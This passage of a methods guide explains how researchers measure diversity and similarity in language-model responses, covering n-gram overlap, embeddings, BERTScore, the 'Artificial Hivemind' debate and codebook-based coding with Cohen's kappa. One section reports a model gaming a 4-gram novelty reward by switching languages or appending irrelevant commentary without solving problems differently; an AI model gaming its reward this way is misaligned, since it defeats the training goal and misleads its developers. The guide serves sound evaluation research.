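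N-grams are good at finding stock phrases, templates and copied passages. In the experiments that introduced distinct-n, four replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of a standard dialogue model's replies on film subtitles. The researchers did not have to guess in advance which phrases would recur. The model's distinct-2 was only 0.014, and changing how it chose its replies, without any training, raised this to 0.066. Copying is also easy to detect, because two people or models writing independently will rarely produce the same run of ten or more words unless they are quoting something.

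### Paraphrase, negation and the floor effect

In the car example, a paraphrase lowered the score far more than a negation did. Negation has even less effect on the score in longer texts. Adding one "not" to a response with 200 different bigrams typically removes one bigram and creates two, so the overlap with the original is 199/202, or about 0.99.

N-gram scores can also stay the same when the wording changes who does what to whom. Lin compares "police killed the gunman" with "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each of the last two shares only the bigram "the gunman" with the first, so they get the same bigram score although one of them reverses the event. ROUGE-L gives the higher score to the sentence that keeps the meaning, 0.75 against 0.50, because it takes account of word order across the whole sentence.

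Using longer n-grams makes a match more informative but also much rarer. These are the Jaccard overlaps for the car example:

| Length of run (n) | A and B (opposite positions) | A and D (same position) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0 |

A shares no more 4-grams with D than with an unrelated text. This is a *floor effect*. When most pairs score 0, moderately different responses get the same score as completely different ones. The effect also weakens the comparison between conditions. If repeated responses from one condition share almost no 4-grams, their average distance is close to the maximum of 1, and the between-condition distance can barely exceed it.

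Even bigram overlap can be so low within a condition that it leaves little room to measure a difference between conditions. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared two answers by the same model to the same questions about images, one from ordinary sampling and one from always choosing the most probable token. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the average bigram overlap was only 0.19. If repeated samples overlapped this little, the within-condition distance would be 0.81. Since the maximum distance is 1, the gap between within-condition and between-condition distance could be at most 0.19, even if the other condition's wording were entirely different.

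### The effect of length

Differences in length can lower an overlap score even when one response contains everything in the other. If a short response has 50 distinct bigrams and a longer one has 200, including all 50, their Jaccard overlap is 50/200, or 0.25, the same as for A and D, which differ in half their wording. The overlap cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger one. If a new system prompt makes responses four times as long, Jaccard distance will therefore rise sharply even if the model keeps all its old sentences.

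Shade and Altmann (2023) showed in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* that collecting more text does not remove this bias. In their model of how vocabulary grows with text length, the Jaccard distance between two texts of unequal length stays above zero even when both come from the same source. The minimum distance depends on the ratio of the lengths, not on the lengths themselves.

One alternative is the *overlap coefficient*, which divides the number of shared items by the size of the smaller set. It gives 50/50, or 1, in the example above. But it treats a very short response as identical to any longer one that contains it, and Shade and Altmann found that it performed worse than Jaccard distance when they compared books. Two books by the same author were closer in vocabulary than two by different authors 80% of the time with Jaccard distance and 67% of the time with the overlap coefficient.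 For books on the same subject, the figures were 63% and 50%. Chance would give 50% in both tests. Whole books are very different from chatbot responses, so a researcher might calculate both measures and check whether they lead to the same conclusion. A large rise in Jaccard distance with little change in the overlap coefficient suggests that one condition mostly adds text.

Length also affects scores for sets of texts. Common words and phrases recur as a text grows, so distinct-n tends to fall and compression ratios tend to rise. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, full news articles had a compression ratio of 2.62, compared with 2.37 for their first three sentences. The full articles also looked more repetitive than GPT-4's much shorter summaries, which scored 2.36. Cutting every text to the same length reversed the order, with 2.27 for the articles and 2.29 for GPT-4.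 Length caused the original difference, and the remaining one is small.

Cutting texts to a fixed length is the usual remedy. *SPA* drops texts under 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100. This discards everything after the 100th word, and dropping short texts may remove more responses from one condition than from the other. A moving window keeps the whole text. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, calculated the share of different words in every run of 50 consecutive words and averaged the results. By this measure, ChatGPT-4.5 used a more varied vocabulary than ChatGPT-4, although its essays were shorter. This method measures repetition within a single text, so it doesn't detect phrases that recur across responses.

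### Choosing n, stop words, stemming and smoothing

Bigrams are a reasonable default for comparing short responses. Counting single words ignores word order, while runs of four or more words are better suited to finding copied passages and templates. The choice of n can change both the size of the score and which condition looks more repetitive. Zhu and colleagues calculated self-BLEU for six text generators with different maximum values of n. TextGAN was the fourth most repetitive with runs of up to two words, but the most repetitive with runs of up to three. Another generator's score fell from 0.92 with runs of up to two words to 0.41 with runs of up to five. A self-BLEU score is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports the maximum n.

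Removing *stop words*, such as "the" and "from", keeps them from inflating the overlap between texts that have little else in common. In Bendre and colleagues' comparison, removing them reduced the single-word overlap for LLaVA-v1.5-7B from 0.34 to 0.27. But common English stop-word lists include "not". Removing every word on such a list turns both A and B into "city ban cars centre" and raises their overlap from 0.67 to 1. Removing the other stop words but keeping "not" lowers it to 0.40 instead. A study of positions should therefore keep negations.

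*Stemming* reduces words to a common root, so that "killed" and "kill" match. It raises the bigram overlap between "police killed the gunman" and "police kill the gunman" from 0.20 to 1. It can also merge unrelated words. For example, the widely used Porter stemmer reduces both "university" and "universal" to "univers". Lin found that neither stemming nor removing stop words changed how well ROUGE agreed with human ratings of single-article summaries, though removing stop words often improved agreement for summaries of several articles. Comparing conditions is a different task, so it is best to choose these settings in advance and check whether the result holds under others.

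*Smoothing* matters for BLEU because the formula multiplies the four precisions, so the score is 0 if any one of them is 0. This happens often with single short responses. Papineni and colleagues expected it to be extremely rare because they pooled the counts over a collection of translations. A and D share six words but no 4-gram, so their BLEU score is 0 without smoothing. One common method replaces a count of zero with 0.1, which gives a score of 0.16 with D as the reference. Another adds 1 to both the matches and the totals for runs of two or more words, which gives 0.32. None of these values is more correct than the others, but a study that mixed the methods could find a difference that came only from the software.

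### Rewarding a model for new 4-grams

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model is rewarded for varied wording instead of varied content. They wanted to stop models from giving nearly the same answer every time after *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a model generates responses and learns to produce more of those that earn a high reward. Their method generates eight responses to each prompt and multiplies each response's quality score by its diversity score. A response's diversity score is the share of the other seven responses that a trained classifier judges to differ from it in meaning.

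To find out whether they needed the classifier, the researchers replaced it with a simple count:

4-gram novelty = different 4-grams found only in this response ÷ all 4-grams in this response

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with each reward and tested on NoveltyBench, which uses a classifier to count how many different answers a model gives to the same prompt. The original model averaged 5.28 different answers. Training for quality alone reduced this to 2.08, the 4-gram diversity reward gave 3.59, and the classifier diversity reward gave 5.49. The two diversity rewards led to similar quality scores.

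The 4-gram reward therefore preserved some variety in content, though a little of its advantage over quality-only training came from a change in how the researchers scaled the rewards, which alone raised the quality-only result to 2.28. The comparison also favours the classifier reward, because the researchers trained their classifier on the same human judgements as NoveltyBench's classifier. But a model trained to vary its meaning should do well on a test of meaning, and the large difference between 3.59 and 5.49 suggests that new wording is a poor substitute for new meaning.

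The same study shows that a 4-gram score may barely reflect a loss of variety. It also reports a version of distinct-4, the number of different 4-grams relative to length. When quality-only training cut the 8B model's number of different answers from 5.28 to 2.08, distinct-4 fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the number of different answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31 while distinct-4 rose from 91.7% to 94.6%, which on its own would suggest that training had made the responses more varied.

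On competition mathematics, the 4-gram reward slightly reduced accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and averaged its results over four sets of problems:

| Reward | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Quality × 4-gram novelty | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Quality × classifier | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The model often earned the 4-gram reward without solving the problems differently. Some responses switched to another language. Others gave the final answer, then discussed how hard the problem was, what the model had learned from it and what score it was likely to get. This added text raised the reward because it contained many 4-grams that the other responses lacked, but it didn't help solve the problem.

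## Measuring similarity with sentence embeddings

Word overlap scores "the city should ban cars from its centre" as similar to a contradictory sentence that reuses most of its words, and as unrelated to "private vehicles do not belong downtown", which agrees with it. Whether sentence embeddings do better depends mostly on the encoder's training.

### How an encoder learns what counts as similar

Most sentence encoders begin as language models that have learned to fill in missing words. Developers then train them further on pairs of related texts, such as questions with their answers, titles with their articles, and sentences with their paraphrases. In the usual method, *contrastive training*, the encoder processes a batch of pairs at once. It should give each text a higher cosine similarity with its own partner than with the other texts in the batch, which serve as unrelated examples. For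 a text a with partner b, a common form of the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is:

loss = −ln [ e^(20 × cos(a, b)) ÷ sum of e^(20 × cos(a, x)) over all candidates x in the batch, including b ]

The factor of 20, a common setting, magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose the partner has a similarity of 0.6 with a, and two unrelated texts have 0.5 and 0.1. The fraction in brackets is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If training lowers the 0.5 to 0.3, the fraction rises to 0.997 and the loss falls almost to zero.

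This loss depends only on the differences between the similarities. Adding 0.1 to all three would leave it unchanged, so this kind of training does not determine what a similarity of 0.8 means. Two good encoders can rank the same pairs in the same order but give them very different similarities.

The training pairs determine what counts as related. "Yes, ban them" and "No, keep them" both answer the car question, so training on questions and answers moves both embeddings closer to the question's and therefore to each other. Some developers add *hard negatives*, which are unrelated examples that look related and can include contradictions. Without them, training does little to separate the two sides of a debate.

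### From a response to one vector

The encoder splits a response into tokens and calculates a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, taking the surrounding tokens into account. Most encoders then average the token vectors, which is known as *mean pooling*. Others use the vector of one special token. Many also rescale the result to a length of 1, which makes it a *unit vector*. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is:

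cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ 25, or 0.96. Doubling every number in one vector changes its length but not its direction, so the similarity stays the same.

Encoders have a maximum input length, and many ignore any text beyond it without warning. The widely used all-mpnet-base-v2 (MPNet) reads only the first 384 tokens by default. If a model tends to give its verdict at the end of a long response, the embedding may not reflect the verdict. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), a software tool for measuring diversity with embeddings, splits long texts into chunks, embeds each chunk and pools the results. This keeps the ending, but if the pooling is a simple average over six chunks, the chunk containing the verdict gets only a sixth of the weight. Studies should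 report how many responses exceeded the limit in each condition, since a condition with longer responses loses more text.

With unit vectors and cosine distance, the gap between two conditions equals, in the long run, half the squared distance between their average embeddings. The gap can therefore be zero even when the conditions differ, as long as their averages are the same. Suppose condition A alternates between two ideas, and condition B alternates between two other ideas whose embeddings have the same average as the first two. The gap is zero, although the conditions have no ideas in common. Real responses are unlikely to cancel out exactly, but partial cancellation can make a difference look smaller than it is.

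### Matching tokens or sentences

A single vector has to represent everything in a response. BERTScore, which the military crisis study used, instead keeps a vector for each token and averages the best matches between one text, the candidate, and the other, the reference:

precision = average over candidate tokens of their highest similarity to any reference token

recall = average over reference tokens of their highest similarity to any candidate token

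BERTScore F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as in ROUGE-L, so it does not depend on which text is the reference. Comparing precision with recall can show how a response changed. If a new system prompt makes a model keep its old points and add others, the old tokens still have good matches in the new response, but many of the new tokens have no good match in the old one.

Raw BERTScores are hard to interpret because even unrelated texts score highly. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) compared short answers by five models with people's replies to the same questions on Reddit. They scored each answer against its best-matching reply, and the models' average F1 scores were between 85.3% and 86.6%. When they shuffled the answers so that each was paired with a different question, the average was still 84.25%.

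A common remedy rescales the score with a baseline b, the average score of randomly paired texts:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

The *RECOM* figures imply a baseline of about 0.82, so rescaling turns one model's raw F1 of 0.856 into 0.21. The rescaled averages ran from 0.198 to 0.266, compared with 0.138 for shuffled answers. Rescaling spreads the scores out but adds no information, because it applies the same linear formula to every score.

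Matching whole sentences is a compromise between the two approaches. The researcher splits both responses into sentences, embeds each one, and finds its closest match in the other response. The score for the pair is the average similarity of these matches in both directions. Suppose two responses both begin "The city should ban cars", but one then mentions exhaust fumes and the other road deaths. The opening sentences match perfectly, but the reasons match poorly. Whole-response embeddings would combine both results into one number, but with sentence matching the researcher can see which sentence has no counterpart.

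Matching individual sentences works less well when their meaning depends on context. "That would make it worse" has little meaning alone, and its embedding may match the same phrase in a response about something else. The number of sentences also affects the score, because a longer response offers more chances of a good match.

### Why answers to one prompt look alike

Two answers to the car question share a language, a topic, some vocabulary and probably a format. All of this raises their similarity, whether or not they make the same point. A toy model illustrates how large this effect could be, though it does not describe any real encoder. Suppose every answer to a prompt has the embedding:

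answer i = √0.7 × p + √0.3 × dᵢ

Here p is a direction that all the answers share because they respond to the same prompt, and dᵢ is the direction specific to answer i. Both have length 1. If the answers' own directions are at right angles to p and to one another, only the shared part contributes to similarity, so every pair scores √0.7 × √0.7 = 0.7, even though the answers have nothing in common except the prompt.

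If two answers' own directions have a cosine similarity of c instead of 0, the similarity between the answers becomes 0.7 + 0.3c. This exceeds 0.8 when c is greater than one third. Even if the two directions are opposite (c = −1), the answers have a similarity of 0.4.

The shared direction adds the same amount to similarities within and between conditions, so it cancels out of the gap. But it also limits how large the gap can be. In the toy model, a difference of 0.2 in c changes the cosine similarity by only 0.06. A researcher should therefore judge a gap against the range of similarities among answers to the same prompt, not against the full range from 0 to 1.

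Another option is to subtract the average embedding of all responses to the prompt before calculating similarities, which removes p in the toy model. The average must cover both conditions together, because subtracting each condition's own average would remove the difference between the conditions. Centred similarities cannot show whether a set of responses is uniform overall, since they average close to zero however alike the responses are.

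### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known claim that language models give similar answers depends on how one interprets embedding similarities. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each query from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they described in detail. They embedded the responses with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and averaged the similarity over all pairs of responses from the same model to the same query. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

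The researchers concluded that individual models repeat themselves and that different models produce similar ideas, and warned that this could make people think more alike. Their paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington Allen School, 2026).

Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the high similarities but disputed what they mean. In their own set of 15 models, most of them newer, the average within-model similarity was 0.805 with the same encoder. They also obtained responses from 43 of the original models. They objected to using random pairs as a baseline because the two responses share no topic. For example, one might be a blurb for an invented religion and the other an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen.

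Their stricter baseline uses pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas. For 15 prompts, a language model assigned each of 100 responses per prompt to one core idea. For 50 prompts, an algorithm clustered the embeddings, and responses from different clusters counted as different ideas. The table compares these pairs with the same-prompt pairs that Jiang and colleagues collected using min-p, a sampling method intended to increase variety.

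| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | not reported | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (language model labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues, min-p) | not reported | 81% | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses share an idea. But Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different labels. This suggests that model responses often have more in common than their prompt. The ratios are rough because the two sides of the comparison used different sets of models, numbers of prompts and sampling settings. They also depend on how finely one divides ideas, since splitting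 one idea into two moves some very similar pairs into the "different ideas" group and raises its scores.

No single threshold would work for every prompt, because the typical similarity of pairs the language model labeled as having different ideas ranged from 0.33 for one prompt to 0.81 for another. A pair with the same idea had a higher cosine similarity than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That may be enough to detect a difference between averages over many pairs, but not to decide whether two particular responses share an idea.

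Average similarity also cannot show how ideas are distributed. An average of 0.80 could come from a set in which every pair scores 0.80, or from one in which 40% of pairs are near-copies at 0.95 and 60% express different ideas at 0.70. Reading the responses settled this question for the metaphors about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found rivers in 80.5% of their own responses. In the original models' responses, they found rivers in 90.2% and weaving, the supposed second cluster, in only 3.3%.

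Jiang and colleagues also looked for convergence by taking, for each query, the 50 most similar responses pooled from 25 models. On average, these came from about eight models. If each model had its own distinct kind of answer, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to separation than to complete mixing, but neither extreme shows how many models to expect if they answered the same query independently.

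The responses in Schaeffer and colleagues' data also differ clearly between models. Their published figures imply an average similarity of about 0.65 between different models' metaphors on the same topic, compared with 0.805 within a model. Models can favour the same image and still be distinguishable in an embedding, perhaps because they phrase or develop it differently.

The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper is more cautious than the version their critics quote. It describes the random pairs as "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence" and the two groups of time metaphors as regions in a two-dimensional picture. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how much of the similarity comes from the prompt and how much from models having the same ideas.

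People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the most direct evidence on whether models are unusually alike comes from human answers to the same prompts. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.657 between human answers, 0.750 between different models and 0.857 within a model. Models' answers were more similar than people's in every language tested except Basque. The fairest comparison is between different people and different models, because one person answering the same question 50 times might also be repetitive. That gap is 0.093, less than half the 0.200 gap between the human and within-model figures. It still suggests that models are more alike than people, though the sizes of these gaps apply only to that study's prompts and encoder.

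### More spread without clearly more ideas

Jiang and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that restoring variety would require changes to how developers train models, partly because min-p had not helped much. Schaeffer and colleagues instead tested five rewordings of the prompt, including one that described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the spread of the embeddings, both within models and in the pooled responses.

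The poet prompt had the largest effect on the pooled responses, but the size of the effect depended on the statistic used to summarise the embeddings. The average cosine distance rose by 30%, from 0.341 to 0.443. *Effective rank*, which estimates how many independent directions the embeddings spread over, rose by 175%, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, calculated from the labels, rose by only 19%, from 3.34 to 3.99, and no measure of the number of ideas changed significantly.

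Much of the added spread may therefore have come from new wording or imagery within familiar ideas. But the labelling would have missed rare ideas, because it kept an idea only if at least 10 of the 100 labelled responses expressed it. Twenty new ideas that appeared once each would have added 20 responses to the unclassified group without raising the count of ideas. The share of unclassified responses rose considerably with the reworded prompt, so rare ideas may also have increased.

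The choice of summary statistic can reverse a topic's ranking. Metaphors about time were the least varied of the 12 topics by average similarity within models, but among the most varied by effective rank. The responses' embeddings were close together, but their small differences pointed in many directions. Average similarity is better for testing a claim that responses are alike, while effective rank is useful for asking whether the differences follow a few patterns or many.

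### How much the result depends on the encoder

Two studies by the same group seem to show an enormous effect of the encoder. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, reported cosine similarities above 99% between model answers and a human-based reference. In the group's later *RECOM* study, the figure was about 29%. Both studies sampled 15,000 questions from the same month of posts on Reddit's AskReddit forum, asked models for answers of under 50 words, and kept about 11,500 questions after removing refusals. But they differed in more than the encoder:

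| | RoBERTa-large study | *RECOM* |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | RoBERTa-large, averaging the token vectors | MPNet |
| Text compared with each answer | One summary of the human replies, written by Llama-3.1-8B | Each human reply separately |
| Score for each question | One similarity | Average over all replies (median of 14 replies) |
| Models | Four | Five, including two from the earlier study |
| Average similarity | 99.1–99.5% | 28.6–29.2% |

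The difference of 70 percentage points therefore does not measure the effect of changing the encoder. A language model's summary probably resembles another model's answer more than one Reddit user's joke or anecdote does. Averaging over many replies with different views lowers the score further.

The encoder was probably still a large part of the cause, because the earlier study's examples show that RoBERTa-large gave high scores to very different texts. One question asked for the strangest unsolved mystery. The reference mentioned the pyramids, several disappearances and a lost television remote. A model answered with Amelia Earhart, whom the reference did not mention, and scored 99.52%. Another answer was a list of common workplace words and scored 97.95% against a reference that described the kinds of replies people had given. RoBERTa-large was trained to fill in missing words but had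 no contrastive training to push unrelated texts apart. The main results included no comparison with shuffled answers, so a reader could not tell whether 99% was high or low for this encoder.

*RECOM* includes that comparison. Shuffled answers scored 4.7% with MPNet, which makes 29% look much more meaningful than it would alone. On the same pairs, MiniLM, a smaller encoder, averaged about 25% for real answers and 5.5% for shuffled ones. Both encoders clearly separated real from shuffled answers, but they ranked the models differently. Mistral-7B came last of five with MPNet and second with MiniLM. The models differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, so neither ranking means much.

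Some encoders measure different properties by design. Su and colleagues compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With MPNet, the average distance between essays was almost the same for people (0.825) and models (0.824). With an encoder trained to represent writing style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The models' essays were thus much more uniform in style, which MPNet did not show.

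Despite this result, people and models may have differed in how varied their ideas were. The MPNet distances are so large that most pairs were probably essays on different topics. If so, differences between topics could have hidden a difference in how varied the essays on each topic were. Calculating the distances separately for each prompt would avoid this problem.

Even the same encoder may give slightly different values on a second run. When Schaeffer and colleagues recomputed embeddings of the time metaphors with the same OpenAI model, some pairwise similarities shifted by up to 0.016. A shift that large could matter if two conditions differ by only 0.02, though it hardly matters for an average of 0.8. Researchers should embed both conditions in the same session, save the vectors, and report the encoder's exact version. Repeating the analysis with a second encoder also takes little effort.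 Schaeffer and colleagues did this with Google's EmbeddingGemma, which gave a within-model average of 0.831 instead of 0.805 but led to the same conclusions about clusters and rewording.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more basic doubt about whether cosine similarity reliably reflects similarity in meaning. Its argument concerns simple linear models like those used in recommender systems, which represent users and products as vectors. Such a model predicts a user's interest in a product by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Doubling the first number in every product vector and halving it in every user vector leaves all the predictions the same but changes the angles between product vectors. For example, products (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but they become (2,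 1) and (2, −1), which have a similarity of 0.6.

If the training loss depends only on the predictions, training does not favour one set of angles over the other. The argument applies less directly to sentence encoders whose loss includes cosine similarity, because changing the angles would change the loss. It applies more to models such as RoBERTa-large, which were not trained to compare whole texts. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite evidence that a few dominant dimensions can determine cosine similarity in language models, and that standardising the dimensions improves agreement with human judgements.

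### Negation and opposite positions

For a study of positions, the measure must above all separate opposite answers on the same topic. In Sparacino and colleagues' test of argument search, almost 40% of an encoder's results took the wrong side, which suggests that general-purpose encoders often fail to separate them.

Token matching has a similar weakness. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) asked seven models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses from the abstracts of the earlier studies each one combined. In one version, it first reversed the factual claims in all the abstracts, and the models mostly accepted the false evidence and wrote false conclusions. It then compared every conclusion with the original using BERTScore and three LLM judges.

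The judges' average score for Gemini Flash 2.5 fell from 3.16 out of 5 with the correct abstracts to 1.01 with the reversed ones, while its BERTScore fell only from 0.855 to 0.845. For the other six models, BERTScore stayed the same or rose slightly, although the judges' scores fell to about 1. Two conclusions that disagree about whether a treatment works may name the same drug, disease and outcome, so nearly every token in one has a close match in the other.

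This test used raw BERTScores, which fall within a narrow range. Rescaling them could not have fixed the result, because linear rescaling cannot lower the false conclusions' average below the correct ones' if it started equal or higher. The study did not test sentence encoders, so its numbers do not measure how often those would fail.

A researcher can test an encoder on the topic of the study before relying on it. For each of, say, 30 responses, the researcher writes a paraphrase that keeps the position in new words and a second version that reverses the position with as few changes as possible. The researcher then counts how often the encoder rates the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the reversed version is. This test is deliberately hard because the reversed version shares more words with the original. A second test, which rewords the reversed version as heavily as the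 paraphrase, shows whether the encoder can detect position when word overlap favors neither version. An encoder that fails both tests may still detect a change of topic, but its similarity scores should not be used as evidence about positions.

Comparing responses with fixed examples of each position sometimes works better than comparing them with one another. The researcher embeds one statement supporting the car ban and one opposing it, matched as closely as possible in length and style. Each response's score is its similarity to the supporting statement minus its similarity to the opposing one, which removes much of the similarity that comes only from the topic. The score is useful only if the encoder separates the two sides, so the researcher still needs to check it against a sample of responses that people have labelled by position.

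## Coding responses into categories

Category coding labels each response with the position it takes. A researcher needs these labels to check whether an encoder separates the two sides of a debate, and can also use them to compare how often each position occurs in the two conditions. In the car example, A ("the city should ban cars from its centre") and C ("private vehicles do not belong downtown") count as "ban", and B, which adds "not" to A, counts as "no ban".

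### Writing and applying a codebook

1. Write down the question that the categories should answer, here "Does the response favour banning cars from the city centre?" A study of the reasons that models give needs a separate codebook.
2. Read a pilot sample from both conditions, perhaps 20 or 30 responses from each, and draft the categories with a rule and an example for each. Leave these responses out of the final comparison, because categories fitted to them could exaggerate a difference that arose there by chance.
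3. Shuffle new responses from both conditions together, remove anything that identifies the condition, such as model names, and have two people code a sample independently.
4. Discuss the disagreements, clarify the rules and repeat with new responses until the coders agree well enough.
5. Code the rest by hand or automatically. Check an automatic coder against human codes for responses that played no part in writing its rules or prompt.

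A codebook for the car question might look like this:

| Category | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Supports keeping private cars out of the centre, in any words | A and C |
| No ban | Opposes doing so | B |
| Mixed | Supports a ban only at some times or on some streets | "Close the centre to cars on Sundays" |
| No position | Discusses the question without taking a side | "Cities have to weigh clean air against access" |
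| Refusal | Declines to discuss the question | "I can't help with political questions" |

Without the last three options, the coder would have to code cautious responses as "ban" or "no ban". A new system prompt may change how often a model takes a side without changing which side it takes, and only these options would show that.

Most of the work in coding responses goes into borderline cases. In *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026), people matched model replies to questionnaire options. One scale ran from "1. never or seldom" to "5. very often", with no words beside the 2 and the 4. Under the study's rules, "often" was not a valid answer because it could mean either 4 or 5, and "4. very often" was not valid because its number and words match different options. Other rules would be defensible, so researchers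 should write their choice into the codebook before anyone sees the results.

An LLM judge, like a human coder, should not know the expected result. Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, asked three LLMs whether passages from cognitive science treat Bayesian models as descriptions of the mind or only as useful tools. Early versions of their prompt named a default category and gave rough frequencies for the categories. Removing these hints lowered the agreement score by about 0.04, which suggests that the hints had inflated it. The researchers revised the prompt on 151 passages coded by an expert and checked it on two further sets of 50. The final prompt scored 0.81 on the first of these sets and 0.76 on the second, which they had held out for the final test.

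### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two coders can agree often simply because one category is very common. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each kept the same category shares but assigned the codes at random. Suppose two coders code 100 responses, each uses "ban" 80 times and "no ban" 20 times, and they agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. If each had used "ban" 50 times, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

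Correcting for chance agreement matters most when the categories are very uneven. In *Scalable and consistent few-shot classification of survey responses using text embeddings*, Mjaaland, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) classified physics students' explanations of why experimental measurements vary. About 89% of the responses that fitted one of three main categories belonged to the same one. On those responses, a program that always chose that category would be right about 89% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

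By a common convention, kappa values above 0.61 show substantial agreement and values above 0.80 almost perfect agreement. These labels are little help in judging whether the codes are good enough for a particular comparison. A kappa of 0.70 may be ample for a difference of 40 percentage points but too low for one of 3. An overall kappa also doesn't show whether the disagreements fall mostly in one condition, so it is worth calculating kappa for each condition separately.

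In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) measured how well people agree on the positions in model responses. They collected 156,240 responses from six models to political propositions, half of them to prompts that didn't ask for a fixed option. They coded 200 of the free-text responses themselves, using four levels of agreement and disagreement plus "none". Their average kappa was 0.59. It rose to 0.68 when they merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", so some of their differences had been about how strong a response's position was, not which side it took.

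They then used a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, to code the rest. With the merged categories, it matched the majority human label on 87% of 100 test responses. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 79% to 92%. The human labels also contain errors, which a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce.

### Choosing a coder

People can interpret a paraphrase or an ironic remark in context, but they tire and their coding becomes less consistent. Two researchers had coded the students' explanations before Mjaaland and colleagues tested their own method, reaching a kappa of 0.85 on 40 of them. Their codes for the full set of 2,899 were much less consistent. Mjaaland and colleagues compared embeddings and found 669 responses that were nearly identical to another response with a different code. For example, "Distance between the slit and the screen"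 and "The distance from the slit to the screen" were in different categories. After a review, the original coders changed 153 codes. The same check would help in a study of positions, but a person must review each pair because near-identical responses such as A and B can deserve different codes.

*Rules* take the least computation of any automatic coding method. A program might code "should ban" as "ban" and "should not ban" as "no ban". This codes A and B correctly but assigns no code to C or D ("the city should keep cars out of its centre"). Anyone can inspect the rules and rerun them with identical results, but they miss any wording their writer did not foresee.

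Stroligo and colleagues compared a simple rule-based word-matching program with several classifiers they had trained on more than 30,000 synthetic examples. The word-matching program did best. It was right 96% of the time on a psychological questionnaire, 90% on school science questions and 74% on a harder knowledge test, compared with 90%, 83% and 65% for the best overall trained classifier.

This result does not carry over to free text. The models had seen the answer options in their prompts and usually repeated them, so the task was mostly to find the chosen option in a wordy reply. The coding rules also counted a paraphrase without a number or letter as no valid answer, which favours a program that can only match words. Coding C as "ban" requires counting paraphrases as valid answers. The annotators dropped every reply they disagreed on, so the test left out some of the hardest cases.

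A *fine-tuned classifier* learns from examples that people have coded. An LLM judge can start from the codebook alone, but the most detailed comparison of the two found a large advantage for fine-tuning. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used 5,072 short German answers about why people take part in a survey panel. Two researchers had coded the answers into 22 categories with a kappa of 0.91. The study measured accuracy by *macro F1*. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's assignments to a category that are correct) and recall (the share of the category's true members that the model finds). Macro F1 is the average over categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

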